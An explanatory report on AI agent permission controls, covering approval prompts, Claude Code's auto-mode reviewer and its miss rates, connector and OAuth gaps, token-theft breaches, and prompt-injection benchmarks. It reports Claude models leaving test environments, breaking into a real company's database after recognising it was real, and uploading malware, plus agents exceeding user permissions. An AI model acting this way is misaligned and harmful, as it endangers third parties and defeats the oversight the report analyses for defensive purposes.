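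Some prompts don't tell even a patient reader enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what would happen. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be part of the action itself. For example, a prompt to send an email can show the recipient's address without showing that the address came from a stranger's document.

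The closest evidence to office work comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three designs:

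| Design | Prompts per person | Approval rate for the unrequested actions they were asked about | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who saw 18 prompts did best, though only slightly better than the second group, which suggests that frequent prompts weren't the main cause of careless approval. The session took only about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue, and no one's real money or messages were at risk. Still, the experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people read the rest more critically.

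Participants who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions the rules could have settled. When the agent asked, they usually agreed. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

Participants in Yan's study refused far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the actions in Yan's study were milder. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, which may also have helped. An office worker may find "Send contract.pdf to this address" easier to judge than a programmer finds a long command.

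### How automatic review works, and what it misses

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it treats a request:

1. Tools that can only read, and edits to files inside the current project, run without review.
2. Everything else, including calls to outside services, goes to a quick check that answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
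3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If the action is still blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the documents it has read. This prevents Claude from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision and keeps instructions hidden in documents from reaching the reviewer. A separate check scans incoming content for such instructions and warns Claude about them. However, the reviewer may not be able to tell where a name or address came from. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also reads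 shortened tool results.

Anthropic has published several error rates. The first three rows below come from its earlier post and the last from the August study:

| What Anthropic tested | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by its own staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
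| The dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 17% is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It is also the most worrying figure, because these actions came from real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the project's history. An office assistant could make the same mistake with "sort out the contract", which might mean edit it or send it.

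Automatic review can also miss actions that are generally harmless but that the user never approved. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers through auto mode. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the developer had previously allowed, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped six of those calls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't designed to track earlier approvals, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's 89% success rate against dangerous commands. But a user who has approved an email to one client can't rely on auto mode to stop the next email from going to someone else.

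In Anthropic's results on prompt injection, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Much of this was due to the models themselves rather than auto mode's reviewer, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode and all approval prompts off.

All of Anthropic's August figures are for Claude Code, and office work may be harder to review. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the programmer is working in, so it can treat anything leaving that repository as suspicious. Office workers routinely send documents to outsiders, so a reviewer for their email would need to tell whether a document was going to the right client. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a sent email can't be reliably taken back, while a programmer can usually restore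 an old version of a file.

### What changed in August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Previously, Claude Code asked before running commands or changing files unless the user had chosen otherwise. Users who had set a different default kept it, and administrators could still set a default for their organization or turn auto mode off. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider had to opt in at first.

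By 12 November, there were fewer exceptions. Interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by other programs or set up for US health-privacy rules still began with manual approval.

Anthropic also extended the change beyond programming. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for them. The change affects connectors. For example, if a small company set its email tool to "Needs approval", Cowork may now rely on the automatic check instead of asking staff.

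Whether the new default, auto mode, makes someone safer depends on what they did before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks off, and nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. If those users switch, auto mode gives them more review than they had, because it ignores their broadest rules. For someone who read every prompt, it is arguably a step backward, as Anthropic conceded in an earlier post.

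Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode and may choose differently for risky work, so the mode may not account for the whole difference.

### What would work better than another prompt?

Commercial agents often make people choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automatic check they can't see into. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines this problem across 21 permission systems. There are ways to reduce the number of prompts besides automatic checks.

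One option is to make "always allow" narrower. Li and colleagues built a prototype that lets the user permanently approve sending attachments from one folder to one recipient, rather than approving all email. The same 16 people tried it alongside ordinary prompts. They chose some form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with the prototype and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and the prototype handled 41.9% of tool calls without asking again. Fifteen of them preferred the prototype. The sample is very small and the researchers were testing their own design, but an approval limited to one recipient is safer than one that covers everybody.

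Another approach is to ask users to approve a whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as a way to reduce approval fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. However, they may be objecting to the quality of the work rather than its safety, and a plan can't include actions the agent decides on later.

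Prompting only for risky actions, as ChatGPT's low-risk setting does, saves time but still relies on a person to make the right choice. In Yan's second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, which is the best such a filter can do, and the participants still approved 46% of them.

Automatic review doesn't depend on the user's attention, and in Anthropic's test it worked equally well at the start and end of a long session. For routine, reversible actions, it is probably better than a prompt that few people will read. It is less suitable as the only check on sending a contract or deleting a customer's records, where even a 5% miss rate could be expensive. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

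An administrator's block doesn't depend on anyone's attention or judgment when the assistant calls a tool. If a company blocks a connector's deletion tool, the five-hundredth attempt to use it fails just like the first. The block also stops legitimate uses, so it suits deletion, which staff can do by hand, better than sending, which may be why they connected the assistant.

In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private data would have stopped the agent from reading bank transactions and private messages, and it would not have blocked anything the agent needed. Only 10 of the 35 people who could set that rule did. An administrator could set it for all of them, provided the company knows in advance that the work never requires that data.

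## Which access do administrators' settings leave uncovered?

An administrator's block stops only the calls that pass through the system where the administrator set it. Vendors document several kinds of access that bypass it. Most of these can be controlled elsewhere, sometimes in another company's product or only on an Enterprise plan.

| What stays open | Setting that doesn't cover it | Control that does |
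|---|---|---|
| Gemini's links to services such as Asana | Google's API controls | The allowlist for Google Workspace Marketplace |
| Connectors on a member's own computer | Claude's connector permissions | The allowlist for desktop extensions, at least in part |
| Work accounts connected to a personal assistant | The company's settings in Claude or ChatGPT | A verified-domain restriction, or a block at the service |
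| Private chats in Microsoft Teams | ChatGPT's limits on teams | Turning off the Teams app |
| Consents from before a policy change | Entra's user-consent setting | Revoking the old grants |

Google says employees can still use one of Gemini's integrations after an administrator changes its app from Trusted to Blocked in API controls. This gap is easy to miss because "Blocked" normally means that an app can't reach any Google data. The likely reason for the gap is that API controls govern what Google data outside apps can access, whereas an integration lets Gemini work in the outside service.

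### Connectors that bypass Anthropic's servers

Claude's connector permissions don't apply to a connector that runs on a member's own computer. If a company blocks the Gmail connector's sending tool but an employee installs a local mail connector with its own login, Claude may still be able to send mail through the local connector.

Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* explains how owners on Team and Enterprise plans can use an allowlist to limit which extensions people use in Claude's desktop app. The allowlist covers extensions, so it may not stop a programmer who sets up a local connector in some other way.

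A local connector that uses OAuth still needs a grant from Google to access mail, and the company's API controls apply to that grant. But Google would probably list the connector under that connector's name, so blocking Claude in those controls wouldn't block the connector.

Claude's connector permissions also don't cover Cowork when a company runs it on a third-party platform. Anthropic tells these companies to use mobile device management, software for configuring employees' computers and phones.

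Administrators' settings for connected apps also don't apply when Claude works through a signed-in browser. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can exclude Claude in Chrome and computer use from a custom role. A company that has blocked `send_email` should check both of these permissions.

### Synced copies and live access

Until October 2026, ChatGPT could get a company's files by using a live action to fetch them from Google Drive when someone asked about them, or by searching an index of content it had copied in advance. In September, OpenAI warned that limits on live actions might not apply to the index, and that choosing what to index might not limit live actions.

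An administrator who turned off live reading from Drive could therefore have left a finance folder searchable through the index. Excluding the folder from the index might not have blocked access on its own either, because ChatGPT could still open its files live for anyone with permission.

OpenAI retired administrator-managed sync on 16 October, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). That closed the gap, but some companies lost finer control over Drive, where administrators had been able to limit the index to particular folders and exclude certain file types. The live controls work only on whole shared drives, so a company that had indexed one folder of a large drive now has to allow the entire drive, block it, or move the folder to a separate drive. OpenAI tells administrators not to rely on their old sync selections to work out what the live app can reach.

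The live controls have gaps too. In Teams, blocking a team covers its channels but not one-to-one, group or meeting chats. If a company blocks the legal team, ChatGPT may still be able to read a lawyer's private chats when that lawyer asks it to. In Drive, blocking every shared drive doesn't block employees' own storage (My Drive), which has a separate setting.

OpenAI itself enforces the list of allowed SharePoint sites, and the list doesn't replace the permissions that Microsoft grants. Microsoft's `Sites.Selected` permission limits an app to sites that an administrator has chosen, but OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* says live search doesn't support it. A company that wants ChatGPT to search only two SharePoint sites therefore depends on OpenAI's software to keep it out of the others.

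Microsoft still offers both synced and federated connectors for Copilot. An administrator who turns off a federated connector should check whether a synced one has already copied data from the same service.

### Work accounts connected to personal assistants

If an employee connects their work Gmail to a personal Claude account, the company's Claude settings don't apply, because that account is outside the company's Claude organization. Source permissions and the OAuth grant still apply, but they may allow Claude to read every message in the mailbox.

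Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that prevents this. A company first verifies that it owns its email domain. When someone connects a supported service, Claude checks the email address of the account they are connecting. If the address is on the company's domain but the Claude account is outside the company, the connection fails and the person sees a message with instructions to use their organization's Claude account.

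OpenAI offers a similar restriction, but a company has to ask OpenAI Support to turn it on and name the apps it wants to cover.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Who turns it on | An Owner, or a custom role that can manage "Identity & Access" | OpenAI Support |
| Services it can cover | 21 | 29 |
| Examples on only one list | Canva, HubSpot, Tableau | Dropbox, GitHub, Trello |
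| Connections made earlier | Stay | Stay |
| Personal accounts in the company's assistant | Still allowed | Allowed unless "Manage domains" excludes them |

The restriction doesn't apply to services that aren't on the lists. GitHub, which may matter most to a software company, is missing from Claude's list, although companies can ask Anthropic to add connectors. Some services also don't provide enough account information for Claude to check. Anthropic gives certain Canva Education accounts as an example, and Claude allows those connections.

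Anthropic says the setting is meant to prevent accidents, not to stop people who move data deliberately. The setting also doesn't notify administrators of failed attempts, so they can't use it to see how often employees try.

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to document an equivalent for personal Copilot or Gemini accounts. Zapier's *Allowed domains for app connections* describes the reverse restriction, which keeps employees from connecting personal accounts to the company's account on Zapier, a service that automates tasks across apps. The feature is in closed beta, supports only Gmail, and doesn't apply to connections that use API keys.

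If an employee connects a personal mailbox to the company's Claude, the assistant may be able to send company documents from an account the employer doesn't control. Claude's verified-domain restriction doesn't prevent this, so the company has to block the sending tool.

The connected service may be unable to tell a company's Claude account from a personal one. In June, a customer posting on Atlassian's forum as 김지호_정보보호사무국_ (2026) asked for a way to let only a chosen Claude organization connect. The customer pointed out that both kinds of account use the domain claude.ai, so filtering by domain doesn't separate them. A company that doesn't use Claude can simply block it at the service for everyone.

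Companies can also claim or block some personal accounts. Anthropic lets companies on Enterprise plans claim existing Claude accounts on their email domain, while those on Team plans can only block new ones. Claiming wouldn't cover an employee who signed up with a private address and then connected their work Gmail. OpenAI lets companies block personal ChatGPT accounts through their network, including in ChatGPT's own apps on company-managed devices, but this presumably wouldn't work on an employee's home computer.

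### Grants that outlast a setting

Most changes that administrators make apply to new connections or to one assistant's behavior. They leave earlier grants in place.

| Administrator's change | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off an action in ChatGPT | ChatGPT's use of that action | The consent at the connected service |
| Turning on a verified-domain restriction | New connections from outside accounts | Earlier connections |
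| Tightening user consent in Entra | New consents that break the rule | Earlier consents |
| Restricting a service in Google | Access by apps the administrator hasn't trusted, including apps already in use | Access by apps with permission for restricted data |
| Revoking a grant in Entra | Access under that grant | Employees' ability to consent again |

Of the first four changes, only Google's restriction revokes existing tokens. Breaches through forgotten grants are a good reason to remove old consents in Entra too.

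According to Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications*, an administrator can see an assistant's permissions by opening Enterprise apps, selecting the assistant and then selecting Permissions. One tab lists consents that administrators gave for the whole organization, and another lists those that users gave. The administrator can revoke the organization's consents on that page, but has to use PowerShell (Microsoft's command-line tool) or Microsoft Graph to revoke users' consents. This is inconvenient because a stricter policy is most likely to leave users' consents in place.

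Microsoft's script for revoking an app's permissions removes all of them, including those that an administrator approved. A company that wants to keep ChatGPT's approved calendar permission but revoke the mail permissions that employees granted earlier needs a more selective command. The company should also tighten its consent policy before it revokes anything, because an employee whose connector stops working may otherwise consent again.

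If an administrator sets an app's access for one department and later chooses a different level for the whole company, Google keeps the department's earlier level. An administrator who blocks an assistant company-wide in an emergency could therefore leave it running in a department where it was already marked as trusted.

OpenAI says that when an employee disconnects one account in ChatGPT, other accounts and connections that an administrator manages can stay active.

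### Why administrators need both consoles

OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* notes that different administrators may control ChatGPT's Drive actions and Google's scopes. If so, each sees only part of the result.

A ChatGPT administrator who turns off file sharing, for example, has to ask the Google administrator whether the scope for it is still allowed. If it is, sharing may work again as soon as someone turns the action back on.

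Administrators can also use Google's console to find assistants that the company never bought. The console lists the apps that have accessed Google data, the number of people using each and the services each requested. An administrator can filter the list by service, for example to find every app that uses Gmail, or download it as a spreadsheet. But the console doesn't show which tools are turned on in Claude or what Claude can reach in Slack. The company has to check Slack's own record of grants in Slack.

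Even the service's list of grants can be incomplete. Microsoft warns that an app may also get access through other systems, such as Exchange's own roles or resource-specific consent in Teams, so the Permissions page in Entra may not show everything an assistant can reach.

Some outside applications can use members' connected apps through ChatGPT. Since October, administrators have been able to review and disable these applications on a page called External access. A Google administrator might see only ChatGPT in Google's list, even if another application made the request through it.

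### What audit logs record

ChatGPT's logs can show whether someone used a connection, which a list of settings or grants can't. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, authentication records can show when people connect and disconnect accounts, and app-activity records can include the request ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the response. Elastic, which makes log-analysis software, also lists tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

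These records come from the Compliance Platform, which is available only on Enterprise and Edu plans. Business plans start with apps turned on but don't include these logs. On Enterprise and Edu plans, log coverage varies by app, and OpenAI advises companies to check each app before relying on its logs for compliance.

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says only a workspace owner can grant access to the text of conversations, while an administrator can grant access to app logs. A security team can therefore investigate a connector without reading everyone's chats. The app logs may still be sensitive, since a logged response from a mail app could contain part of an email.

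OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to export them continuously. A grant can easily last longer than the log entry for its connection, so Google's or Entra's list of current grants is a better place to look for old ones.

A company's ChatGPT logs also don't cover employees' personal accounts. Suppose the logs show that 40 people have connected Google accounts, while Google's console lists 55 users of ChatGPT. Some of the other 15 may have connected work accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts. Others may have disconnected in ChatGPT without revoking the grant at Google, or may use Google only to sign in. The administrator would have to ask them which applies. Part of the difference may also be due to a delay in Google's list, which can take 48 hours to show a new or revoked token.

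## What harm has come through broad grants, and which limits would have reduced it?

In each of the two clearest cases, attackers stole OAuth tokens from the maker of an AI product and used them to access the services its customers had connected. Narrower grants, an administrator's refusal to approve the connection, or earlier revocation of the tokens could have reduced the damage. Approval prompts and blocked tools would not have helped, because the attackers bypassed the product's own controls. These controls matter more when an assistant itself misuses its access, and most of the evidence about such misuse comes from experiments.

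| Case | Who gave the access | What outsiders or AI models reached | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Probably administrators at the companies that used it | Salesforce records, possibly at more than 700 organizations, and a few mailboxes | Less access for Drift's account; earlier revocation |
| Vercel, April 2026 | One employee | The employee's Google account, then some customers' stored settings | Administrator approval for new apps |
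| Anthropic, October 2026 | Unknown | Some sales, HR and IT systems | Unknown, because nobody has named the software |
| An MCP server without a login | Nobody | More than 5,000 customer records | A login |
| Claude's security tests, July 2026 | Nobody | Systems at three organizations | Closing the test machines' internet connection |

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, attackers broke into Salesloft and stole the access and refresh tokens Drift used for its connections.

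Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The data included customer accounts, sales opportunities, staff details and support cases. The attackers then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google believes these credentials were the main target. It told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

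Administrators probably set up most of the connections. Google advises companies to check what the "Drift connection user" did in Salesforce, which suggests that Drift worked through one account per company rather than each salesperson's. If so, requiring administrator consent didn't protect these companies, because their administrators had approved a legitimate product and someone then stole its tokens.

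Giving that account less access would have helped. Larsen and colleagues don't list Drift's permissions, but the attackers requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. An agent that finds sales leads needs contacts and opportunities, but it probably doesn't need old support cases, where customers may well have pasted passwords. A company that hid those cases from Drift's account would have lost less, though one that used Drift to answer support questions might have needed to leave them visible.

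Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. If a company had stopped using Drift and revoked its grant in July, the attackers would have had no valid token for that company's Salesforce account.

The attackers also had tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked the tokens, so they may have worked for about a week longer than the Salesforce ones. Google says the attackers could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift. If Drift had used domain-wide delegation, they could have reached other mailboxes at the same company.

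### One employee's "Allow All" at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. One of its employees used a work Google account to sign up for AI Office Suite, a consumer product from the startup Context.ai. The product's agents could write documents and presentations and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

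In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. In April, partly through information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February. Context.ai didn't mention this infection in its statement.

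Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker read environment variables that some of Vercel's customers had not marked as "sensitive". Environment variables are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel has since promised stronger defaults for them.

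Administrator approval is the limit most likely to have stopped this. Google allows unknown apps by default. If Vercel had blocked them, the employee would have had to ask for approval, and an administrator would have seen a small company's consumer product requesting access to everything. That request seems easy to refuse. The drawback is that employees also have to wait for approval of harmless apps.

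It is less clear whether a narrower scope would have been enough. Neither company has listed the permissions behind "Allow All" or explained how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole account. A token for reading a calendar would surely have been less useful to the attacker, but one for reading mail might still have been dangerous, since other services send sign-in links and password resets by email.

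Revoking the tokens in March might also have worked, because closing the product didn't end users' grants. But neither company says when the attacker first used the token from Vercel, so even March may have been too late.

Vercel published the app's OAuth client ID so that other administrators could look for it, because the theft may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations. Vercel emphasizes the compromise at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel wasn't a customer and that Vercel's own settings allowed the grant. Both accounts can be true, and a different decision at either company might have prevented the breach.

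### How researchers got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, HR and IT, and that Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. Cathedral's draft report lists salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

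Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

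According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic said the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, not fully following the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

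Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's invitation. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that connected third-party apps are a risk for every company.

Nobody has named the vendors or the flaws, so it isn't clear which OAuth grant, if any, was to blame. Limiting each program's access generally limits what a flaw in it can expose. An HR program that can't read Slack messages, for example, can't leak them. But that limit might also stop the program from sending the notifications the company bought it for.

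Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. This broad measure presumably left Anthropic's own staff without those tools.

### Access that nobody granted

Consent settings do not help if a system has no consent step. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* describes a server that gave access to a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use but had left out the login, so anyone who could connect to the server could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. A careful OAuth grant between the server and the customer database would not have prevented this, because the server would have used its own access on behalf of any caller.

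AI models can also find access that nobody meant them to have. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments in three incidents and broken into real organizations. The organizations hadn't noticed the break-ins. According to The Record, Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet.

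GovTech reported an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognizing that the system was real. In another incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public download site, and fifteen systems downloaded it within about an hour.

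These were hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how Claude behaves with someone's mailbox. A closed network would have prevented what happened, but an administrator's connector settings would not have, because the models weren't using connectors. The tests do show that an assistant can use credentials it comes across, for example in a file it has permission to read.

### Which limit works against which cause?

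An attacker may steal a token from a legitimate product, as happened with Drift and Context.ai. Someone may approve an app built to deceive them. An assistant may also misuse access it was properly given, because of a prompt injection or because it did more than its user asked.

| Limit | Stolen token | Deceptive app that a user approved | Misled or overreaching assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Reduces what the thief can do | Reduces what the app can do | Reduces what the assistant can do |
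| Tool blocked in the assistant | No effect | No effect | Stops that tool |
| Approval prompt in the assistant | No effect | No effect | Helps if the user notices the problem |
| Administrator approval | Helps if the administrator refuses the product or some scopes | Can stop the app before it gets a token | Helps only by keeping scopes out of the grant |
| Revocation | Ends access once someone knows of the theft | Ends access once someone recognizes the app | Ends access, usually after the harm |

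None of the five cases involved a deceptive app. Context.ai's was a real product, although the employee's click on "Allow All" would have looked the same for a deceptive one. Microsoft's rules on verified publishers target deceptive apps, so they would probably not have stopped Drift or Context.ai, which both came from identifiable companies with no apparent intent to steal anything.

A narrower scope is the most widely useful limit here because it limits the damage even before anyone knows something is wrong. But the scope must still include the permissions the assistant needs, so if the assistant has to send mail, anyone who steals its token can send mail too.

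An assistant can also exceed its instructions without any attacker. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents handled simulated customer-service requests under a written policy, and a language model judged whether they had broken it. The judge found a violation in 9.7% of sessions without a guard. The rate was about 15% for the two smallest models and between 5.1% and 7.6% for three larger ones, so the leading assistants may well break policy less often.

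The forbidden calls included 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 calls that involved something belonging to another customer, with some calls counted in both groups. Software that required confirmation would have caught the unconfirmed changes. If each agent had worked through the customer's own account, the service would have refused the calls on other people's bookings or orders. A company loses this account-level protection when it gives its agent one shared credential.

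Some overreach happens when a model chooses a more powerful tool than the task needs. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models sometimes treat a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a scenario with six tools that can all make the same HR change. Three use the normal HR process, with its checks and audit log, and the other three bypass it, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

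Blocking the three riskier tools has almost no downside in that scenario, because the ordinary ones can do the whole job. If an ordinary tool fails for a minute, the agent has to try again instead of using the database. Administrators rarely get such an easy choice, because more often the same tool does both the useful work and the damage.

### Do AI apps have more access than they need?

Many do, but most published figures measure something else, such as how much an app can access or whether it checks who is calling.

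| Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market | Scanned their code for sensitive functions | 56% could use the network, 48% could use system functions such as starting other programs, and 24% could use files |
| 68,312 agent skills | Looked for access beyond what the task needed, then checked the suspicious cases | 9.6% had excess access |
| 6,137 MCP servers | Tested how they authorize callers | 46.4% had missing or reused checks |
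| 7,973 live remote MCP servers | Connected to each and recorded its login method | 40.55% had none |

The figures for MCP Market come from *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). They show what connectors can access, but not whether that access is excessive. A connector for a web service has to use the network, so the 56% would be unsurprising even if every developer had been careful. The finding that local MCP servers usually run with few barriers around them is more worrying, because a program that needs the network may also be able to read the user's files.

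*SkillScope* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often skills lead agents to do more than a task requires. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent to do a kind of task. *SkillScope* flagged 8,328 skills and confirmed the problem in 6,590 of them. The written instructions were at fault in 5,541 skills and the code in 1,498, with 449 counted in both groups. *SkillScope* calls the problem widespread. I would put it less strongly, since about nine out of ten of the skills it examined had no confirmed problem. But at that rate, someone who installs ten skills has about a 64% chance of getting at least one with the problem.

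A list of permissions isn't enough to prevent harm, because instructions can lead an agent to misuse access it already has. For example, a skill for summarizing invoices could tell the agent to search a whole mailbox through a Gmail connection the user approved months ago. Neither Google nor the user would see a new request for access.

The 46.4% figure comes from *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), which tested whether MCP servers confirm who is calling a tool. The problem there is a missing check rather than a broad grant, because a server might accept one program's authorization and then let another program use it, however narrow the original scope was.

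The figure for missing logins should also be read with some caution, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some of these flaws could have let an attacker take over an account. But the researchers could test only a small part of the 2,428 OAuth servers they had found. Strict company controls kept them out of 316, for example, and those may be more secure.

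Excess access is an old problem that also occurs outside AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found too much access in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. The paper suggests that excess access persists because the people and programs with it mostly don't use it. An unused permission causes no error messages, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

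That explanation is less reassuring when the program is an agent. An ordinary program does what its developer wrote, so a permission it doesn't use tends to stay unused until someone breaks in. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, so it may use a permission for the first time at any point, including just after reading a malicious email.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined programs that connect to MCP servers, mostly AI assistants, and found that 77.2% of those it could classify let users turn servers or tools on and off. In the rest, a user who wants to disable one risky tool may have to remove a server or edit the code.

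### How much do tool limits prevent, and what work do they stop?

Researchers often test limits by hiding instructions in the data an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, does this with tasks such as answering email and paying bills. The results below for detailed rules come from *Progent* (2025), and the others come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026).

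| Limit on the agent | Benchmark | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules for each tool call | AgentDojo | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or none |
| Detailed rules for each tool call | ASB | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none |
| Only the tools in a plan made from the user's request | AgentDojo | About 93% less success | At least 15% of tasks need a tool that the plan leaves out |
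| Only the tools a model selects before the agent starts | AgentDojo | 6.5% still succeeded | None |

Progent's rules can depend on both the tool an agent uses and the details of the call, such as who will receive an email. This supports the case for OpenAI's parameter constraints, although Progent's rules are tailored to each task, while an administrator's list has to suit everyone's tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which to trust.

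The two studies disagree about whether selecting whole tools for an agent stops legitimate work. Progent found that it stopped more legitimate work than Progent's own rules did, and also allowed more attacks. The 2026 study found that it stopped none. The difference may be partly due to the models that chose the tools, since a better model is less likely to leave out a tool the agent needs.

The reasoning behind Progent's objection still applies to administrators' settings, because a setting for the whole email tool can't distinguish between a client's address and an attacker's.

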